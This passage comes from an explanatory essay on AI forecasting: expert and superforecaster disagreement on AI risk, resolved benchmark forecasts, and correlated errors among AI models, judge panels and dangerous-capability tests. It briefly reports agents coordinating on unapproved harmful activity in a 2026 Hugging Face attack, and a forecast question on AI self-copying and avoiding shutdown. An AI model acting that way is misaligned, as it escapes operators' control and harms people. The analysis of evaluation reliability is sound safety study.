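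The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

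| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that the project's arguments were not the reason their forecasts changed. The sceptics and the worried group could each summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group, but their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

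Differences between the two situations may explain the apparent conflict with the Zurich experiment. Few students have a firm opinion about the length of the Swiss-Italian border, while people who have thought about AI risk for years have firm views on that subject. Lorenz and colleagues found that social influence did less harm when people were more confident in their answers. The participants had also heard many of the arguments before the project began, so any influence from colleagues may already have taken place.

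A lack of convergence between the groups therefore doesn't mean that the people within each group are independent. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. Each premise would affect the average estimate of the people who share it. Each group also drew mostly on a single professional or social circle. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community.

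The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. This habit of mind could have produced their estimates. But a reader of the institute's summary suggested that the position itself may require such arguments, because people who expect a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts heavily against it. That is a fair reason to take the sceptics seriously, though it would be stronger if their records included questions about unprecedented events decades away.

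One finding suggests that social influence could still matter later. When participants looked for events that would change their minds, both groups found it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change theirs. If people treat a colleague's change of mind as new evidence, a single persuasive paper could be counted many times, first by its readers and then by everyone who noticed that those readers had changed their minds.

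### When agreement is worth something

Common information isn't a defect in itself. Astronomers all use the same equations to predict an eclipse, and their predictions agree to within seconds because the equations are right. It would make no sense to look for astronomers who use different equations just to make their errors less correlated.

Suppose the ten forecasters' private evidence is still typically off by 10 years, but the published trend is off by only one. If they ignore the trend and average their private evidence, the result will typically be off by 3.2 years. If they all copy the trend, they will be off by one year. Their errors will then correlate perfectly and their effective number will be 1, but they will be about three times as accurate. The effective number measures a group's accuracy relative to one of its own members, so it doesn't measure how accurate that member is.

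Agreement among experts is stronger evidence for a claim when they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and ten experts each judge such claims correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all ten accept the claim, the odds in its favour are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten relied on one report that is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, because they would have agreed whether or not the report was right.

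Astronomers use the same equations to predict eclipses, but many past eclipses have tested those equations, so predictions based on wrong equations would have failed long ago. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophe. Agreement among experts about AI catastrophe would be more convincing if they had reached it separately from different kinds of evidence, or if people had changed their minds because of an observation that could have turned out differently.

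The adversarial collaboration looked for observations of that kind. One of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems can do things like copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who mostly weren't persuaded by theory, said that real demonstrations would change their views. The worried group said they would be less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding. If the two sides move closer after a result like this, it will be because of evidence that both chose in advance. The expected movement is small, however. When the researchers paired participants from opposite sides and compared their forecasts, one of the best questions was expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the median pair's 22.7-point gap.

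## What resolved forecasts about AI show

A few forecasts about AI have already resolved. Most concern test scores and other measures of progress one to three years ahead, and none concerns a catastrophe. But each outcome shows how far off the forecast was and in which direction, so together the outcomes can show whether forecasters tend to be wrong about AI in the same way.

### Fast AI and slow hydrogen

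The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the XPT forecasts of 2022 with the outcomes known by mid-2025. Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

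| Test | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better on all four measures than both groups expected. The experts' miss on QuALITY was small, since they had given the result a 43.5% chance, but the superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a chance of only about 2.3%.

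Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Averaging all their errors would partly cancel the AI errors against the climate ones and hide both, as happens when poll errors are averaged across different elections.

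In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. The AI experts may have done better on AI because they knew the field, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. The four AI questions can't show which explanation is right, since either would lead people to give fast progress a higher probability.

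The institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If accuracy scores follow a normal distribution, the median did better than roughly 84% of participants. But the median forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were still far off, because most participants had been too optimistic.

Individual participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would miss a rare event, such as a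 nuclear attack, if one did happen. It would also have done terribly on the AI tests. The trend rule is a fairer comparison for those tests, because someone who forecasts well below the trend needs a reason to expect a slowdown.

### LEAP's short-run forecasts

AI progress has already outpaced some of LEAP's forecasts. In its fourth survey, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, panellists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

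This miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts' forecast amounted to about two. When the survey went out, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number AI systems had collectively solved. Each problem was worth almost 7 points. The test's problems also change over time, and later sets may be harder. Still, the question was about the best score, so it will resolve at 33% or higher, more than twice the median forecast.

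The eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question on METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks an AI system can do, measured in the hours a human expert would need. At the 80% level, the system must succeed four times out of five. The best time horizon at that level was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

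In less than three weeks, the measure had risen by 84% of the amount experts expected over more than eight months. It had already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast. Almost any further progress before the end of the year would take it past the experts' forecast too. The rise was this fast partly because of when METR published, since months of development can appear in a single result. A few panellists may also have seen the result before they answered, which would have made the group's forecast look slightly better than it was.

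Forecasters' revisions can also be checked for shared errors before outcomes are known. People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, so if a panel keeps revising in one direction, its earlier forecasts probably had a shared error. LEAP's eighth survey repeated one of its first questions, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

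ESPAI forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction. From 2016 to 2022, the expected date for machines that can do every task hardly changed, while the expected date for automating every occupation moved almost three decades later. In 2023 both dates moved earlier, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. People who remember only the 2023 shift could easily conclude that AI researchers have always revised toward faster progress. Each survey had a different set of respondents, so the changes between surveys don't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

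### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2025 LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, six of them still unsolved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI had been more cautious, with a combined forecast of a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by about 2050.

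AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof, produced by one of the company's internal systems, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released the proof in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof "working with Claude", the company's AI model, according to a statement quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026).

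The Riemann proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day after its release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the proof and the statement it proves, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

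A 60% forecast is reasonable for something that then happens, but the solution came surprisingly early. If the chance of a solution had been the same each year from 2025 to 2040 and came to 60% overall, the chance of one in the first year, roughly how long the panel had to wait, would have been only about 6%. The same calculation for the ESPAI forecast gives about 7% for the first three years. These figures are probably too high, since most people who expect AI to improve would put more of the probability in later years.

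Those who gave less than 30% were further off, but the official record may take a while to show it. LEAP resolves this question using reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If the AI had a human partner, five mathematicians also vote on whether the AI's help was substantial. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the first problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) welcomes the Riemann proof as historic but defends taking time to evaluate it, which also depends on mathematicians coming to understand the argument.

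Panellists also gave forecasts for the end of 2027 and 2030. Under LEAP's rules, the answer is "No" if there is no credible report from the Clay institute by the forecast date. The 2027 question could therefore resolve "No" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026, and the people who had expected the slowest progress would score best. Anyone who uses resolved questions to measure shared error has to check that the resolutions aren't biased in one direction.

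### A survey that came close

The best evidence against a constant tendency to underestimate AI comes from a survey by the AI Digest. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results. About half of the questions concerned tests related to AI research:

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of the expected gain |
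|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Respondents who knew this had to predict a further rise of only about 16 points. The RE-Bench result may understate what AI could do, since it comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two other leading models.

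Results outside the tests were more mixed. The median respondent underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But the median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

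The written explanations help show where some of these errors came from. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting revenue, but the OpenAI part of that figure was several months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Like the low baseline in LEAP's question about work hours, the outdated figure may have lowered everyone's forecasts, but it wasn't the main problem. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

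On Cybench, many respondents assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest hacking ability. Another common argument, that AI was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, affected forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI thinks the argument was right, but the "high" rating also applied if AI could help people with basic training create a known kind of threat, and respondents had underestimated that possibility.

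These respondents were far from typical. The AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Expecting fast progress may not explain why they did better on the tests than the XPT's participants, most of whom didn't expect it. Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance.

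The forecast horizon probably matters more. AI Digest asked about the year ahead, while the XPT questions covered almost three years. ChatGPT was released one month after the XPT ended, and the field then attracted much more money and talent. Forecasters in early 2025 already knew about this growth and could extrapolate from it.

### Four misses or one surprise

The four AI tests in the XPT look like strong evidence that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities. That is about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. Forecasters who gave such low odds to what happened probably misunderstood something.

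But the outcomes were related. Companies made language models larger and trained them to reason step by step, and the same models improved at school mathematics, factual questions and reading. In the extreme case, where fast progress on the hardest test always comes with fast progress on the others, the chance of all four equals the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% by the experts' figures and 2.3% by the superforecasters'. The results would then be a mild surprise for the experts and a larger one for the superforecasters, but even 2.3% is far higher than 1 in 32,000.

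The truth lies between these extremes, and the AI Digest results suggest that the tests are closely linked. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with their scores on the other three tests, possibly because all five reflect one general ability. The five accurate medians may therefore reflect one good guess about how much AI would improve in 2025, with smaller errors on particular tests. This dependence weakens the evidence for accuracy in this survey, and it also weakens the evidence for error in the XPT.

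The formula for the effective number of opinions also works for questions, using the correlation between a group's errors on two questions instead of between two people's errors. If that correlation averaged 0.1 over all pairs, the 38 resolved XPT questions would give as much information about the group's usual lean as about eight independent questions. At 0.3, they would give as much as about three. The real pattern is probably less even, with strong correlations among the AI questions, others among the climate questions, and hardly any between questions about hydrogen prices and those about reading tests.

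The more recent misses may overlap in the same way. GPT-5.2's programming score, METR's result for Mythos and the two mathematical proofs all came from the rapid improvement of models between late 2025 and late 2026. Counted separately, they are four successes for people who expected fast progress, but a single premise about the pace of AI could explain most of them. This period could reasonably count as a second surprise, after the one in the XPT, because LEAP's panellists already knew about the progress up to 2025 and could have adjusted their forecasts.

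The evidence for a shared error about pace is moderately strong. Two or three surprises in the same direction could still be chance, since even an unbiased panel that made three errors would make all three in the same direction one time in four.

If one mistaken premise caused several misses, it probably also affects the unresolved forecasts that rest on it. The errors in forecasts for 2030 would then be in the same direction as those for 2026. But forecasters learn from their misses and can overcorrect, as American pollsters may have done in 2026, so it is risky to predict the direction of the next error even from a well-established bias.

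### Accuracy about pace and beliefs about danger

In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and they also gave a much lower chance of extinction from AI. Their underestimates of progress do not establish that their risk estimates were also too low. To see whether accuracy was related to concern about risk, the institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their views on the risks by 2100. Accurate participants were about as worried as inaccurate ones, and the correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

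This result doesn't rule out a link between skill and concern about AI, because 38 related questions measure skill only roughly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern is 0.2, and the correlation between skill and scores on these questions is 0.5. If nothing else connects scores with concern, the correlation between them would be only about 0.1. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. The questions also cover nuclear weapons, climate technology and other subjects, so the scores don't measure how well someone understands AI.

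A score based only on AI questions would have a different weakness, because it could favor worried people even if they had no special insight into what makes AI dangerous. People who expect fast progress have recently been more accurate about AI, and LEAP's higher risk estimates for rapid progress suggest that they may also be more worried about it.

Benchmarks measure how capable AI is becoming, which is only one part of a risk estimate. Someone who thinks that even very capable AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe has little reason to raise that number just because a model solved five programming problems instead of two. But someone who puts that chance at 20%, and had expected AI that capable to take a century, has good reason to worry more about the next few decades.

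Benchmarks may not even settle how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AI to match people across the board fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that this will take decades. Crucially, they disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward such systems. Both could forecast next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most jobs.

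More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others concern the number of people in work and the share of the American economy from software and information services. The answers will show whether forecasters misjudged AI's wider effects as well as its test scores, but a forecaster could get them all right and still be wrong about the chance of a catastrophe.

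## Shared errors among AI models and safety tests

People now use AI models to forecast events and to judge what other models write. To evaluate an AI system, they often combine the verdicts of several models or the results of several tests. This combination, called an evaluation ensemble, can contain shared errors, just as a poll average or an expert survey can. Shared errors are easier to measure in AI models than in human experts because researchers can give hundreds of models the same thousands of questions and check the answers.

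### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Before language models existed, software engineers proposed making programs more reliable by having several teams write each one separately, running all the versions, and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the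 failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 inputs on which at least two programs failed, given how often each program failed.

The students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of zero or 180 degrees.

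*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Programs written by different agents in different languages contained the same faults, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

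Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, however, the average trio would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs. The 5,452 trios that did fail each failed on about 416 inputs, nearly all of the 429, so a large group of programs probably had the same fault. A vote among three protects against such a fault only if at most one of the three programs has it.

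*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a broader experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. It reports that a vote among five models achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the models had failed independently.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is poor evidence of shared errors. A better measure is how often they give the same wrong answer on the questions they both miss. The chance baseline depends on the number of options. On four-option questions, two models that chose among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

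Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public collections of test results. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, and the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions that both missed. In the other, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average pair agreed on 42.3% of the questions that both missed, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. In both collections, the average pair was more than a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

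Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they had the same developer, a similar size or the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these similarities. In the four-option collection, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than a panel of mediocre ones.

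Some of this agreement doesn't require the models to be similar. If one wrong option attracts 60% of wrong answers and the other two attract 20% each, two models that err independently will agree 44% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly. Mistakes in the answer key also create agreement. A perfect model would be marked wrong only where the key is wrong, so any two perfect models would give the same "wrong" answers. This could account for part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

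Bad labels probably don't explain all of the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 verdicts that a specialised judging model had got wrong with high confidence, and gave the same items to three general language models. The three models repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. In a sample drawn the same way from another judge's errors, 12 items were about health, and physicians had agreed unanimously on the right verdict for 11 of them.

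### Three models forecasting the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured each forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula given earlier, three forecasts with that mean correlation have an effective number of about 1.2. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

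Some of this correlation is luck. Suppose two forecasters correctly give heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin. Both are off by 50 percentage points in the same direction each time, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models, helps show how much luck there was. If all of the crowd's error was luck and each model's error included the same amount, the rest of the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5, and the effective number would be about 1.5.

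The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Removing these questions left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast just before November with its forecast from February 2023 onward. The crowd moved toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. Some of that movement could have happened without the models' influence, because forecasts usually move toward the truth as news arrives and the models' answers were partly right. After adjusting for the outcomes, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' answers, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

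The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out a small influence. It also covers a period of about three months, before any of the three models existed. A second test compared the models' typical errors in five subject areas with the crowd's. The two patterns were similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) and dissimilar afterward (−0.28). Spiro takes this as a sign that the models learned their biases from people, but a correlation across five points is weak evidence.

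### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use panels of models to avoid depending on one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

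Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. The average was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Kohli also estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another at different levels of difficulty, and simulated independent votes using those rates. The table compares the simulated votes with the real ones on four sets of 1,000 items.

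| Task | Best single judge | Vote of nine judges | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI responses | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the first task, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated, and reweighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

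People also disagree about what follows from a sentence, so the human labels are not always a matter of fact. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel's effective number rose only to 2.7. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the first three tasks.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 15 models that answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

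A person who doesn't know which model is best still gains from a majority vote, though much less than if the models' errors were independent. Manrique and colleagues conclude too strongly that voting does not help because the models fail together. The 15 models averaged about 75% on the legal questions, and the vote beat all but four of them. With independent errors, a majority of 15 such models would have been right on about 98% of the questions. On Kohli's first task, the vote was 4.5 points better than the average judge.

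### Many copies of one model

Asking the same model many times is a cheaper way to build a panel. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did this with 15 fairly small models and 529 rough-estimation questions, collecting about 2.5 million answers. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of one.

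Averaging thirty answers from copies of the same model reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. The errors specific to each answer were unrelated, as the usual argument for averaging requires, but in the typical model they made up only about a tenth of the variation in error, and every copy shared the rest.

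Part of the shared error is that all 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, as if pulled toward about two million, so asking a different model does not correct it. When copies of a model read and revised each other's answers over three rounds, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared part of the error stayed as large as before. The students in Zurich who saw each other's estimates behaved in much the same way.

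The same dependence can affect AI systems' actions as well as their estimates. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, point to the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. If near-identical agents share a weakness, adding more of them provides little extra protection.

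### Choosing models that differ

Mixing models can reduce shared errors, but choosing them from different companies is a poor way to ensure that they differ. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies, and one of these pairs was Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

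Tieman and Markou instead compared how models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately. Texts with similar phrasing and structure compress well together. The researchers then shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the measurement so they could subtract the effect of length and letter frequencies. The result measures how differently two models compose their answers.

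The compression measure modestly predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Majority votes by panels of five very different models were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for randomly chosen panels of equally capable models. With the compression measure held fixed, models whose answers differed more in meaning didn't share fewer errors.

When forecasts are combined, including a dissimilar model can help more than including a slightly more accurate one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 resolved questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but its forecasts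 were less like the others'. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

The researchers work for a forecasting company, Mantic, and they picked the team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so the advantage may be smaller on new questions. Mixing models was less successful for rough estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, but no mixed team did better than its most accurate model.

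### Shared errors without an answer key

Outside benchmarks, nobody has a key to check the answers against, and two models' agreement may be the only sign that a claim is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the rate of false agreement is

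$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%. Using more accurate models can therefore reduce shared errors more than using more varied ones.

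The researchers found something close to this in 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a model treats a claim as true from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

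Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one must be true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The proportion of such cases is a minimum for false agreement, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

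In three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but without labels the check could prove only 2% to 11%. A detector trained on labelled examples found more. On one dataset, reviewing the 10% of jointly accepted claims it ranked most suspicious would have caught 78% of the false ones. The detector was much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets. Comparing the two models' internal activity worked no better than using the better of the two alone, and a probe trained simply to recognize true claims did best.

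### One cause that defeats every test

Several tests of a single system can also share errors. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI-written software. If an agent misunderstands what a program should do and writes both the program and its tests from that misunderstanding, the program will pass. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the mistake from the first agent's code or notes.

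Suppose evaluators run three tests for a dangerous ability, and each test misses the danger 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three happen together with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that in 10% of cases a common cause defeats all three tests at once. In the other 90%, each test must miss independently with probability 11.1% if its overall rate is to stay at 20%. The chance that all three miss is then

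$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.111^3 \approx 10.1\%.$$

| | Independent misses | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One given test misses | 20% | 20% |
| Two given tests both miss | 4% | 11.1% |
| All three tests miss | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Ten such tests all miss | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Checking each test separately would not reveal the difference, because every test has the same miss rate in both columns. Adding more tests would not help much either. Halving each test's own 11.1% miss rate leaves the chance that all the tests miss at about 10%, whereas halving the frequency of the common cause reduces it to about 5%.

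The difference affects how much evaluators can conclude from clean results. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that a system has the dangerous ability, and the tests never raise a false alarm. One clean result lowers that chance to 2.2%. Three clean results lower it to 0.09% if the misses are independent, but only to 1.1% with the common cause.

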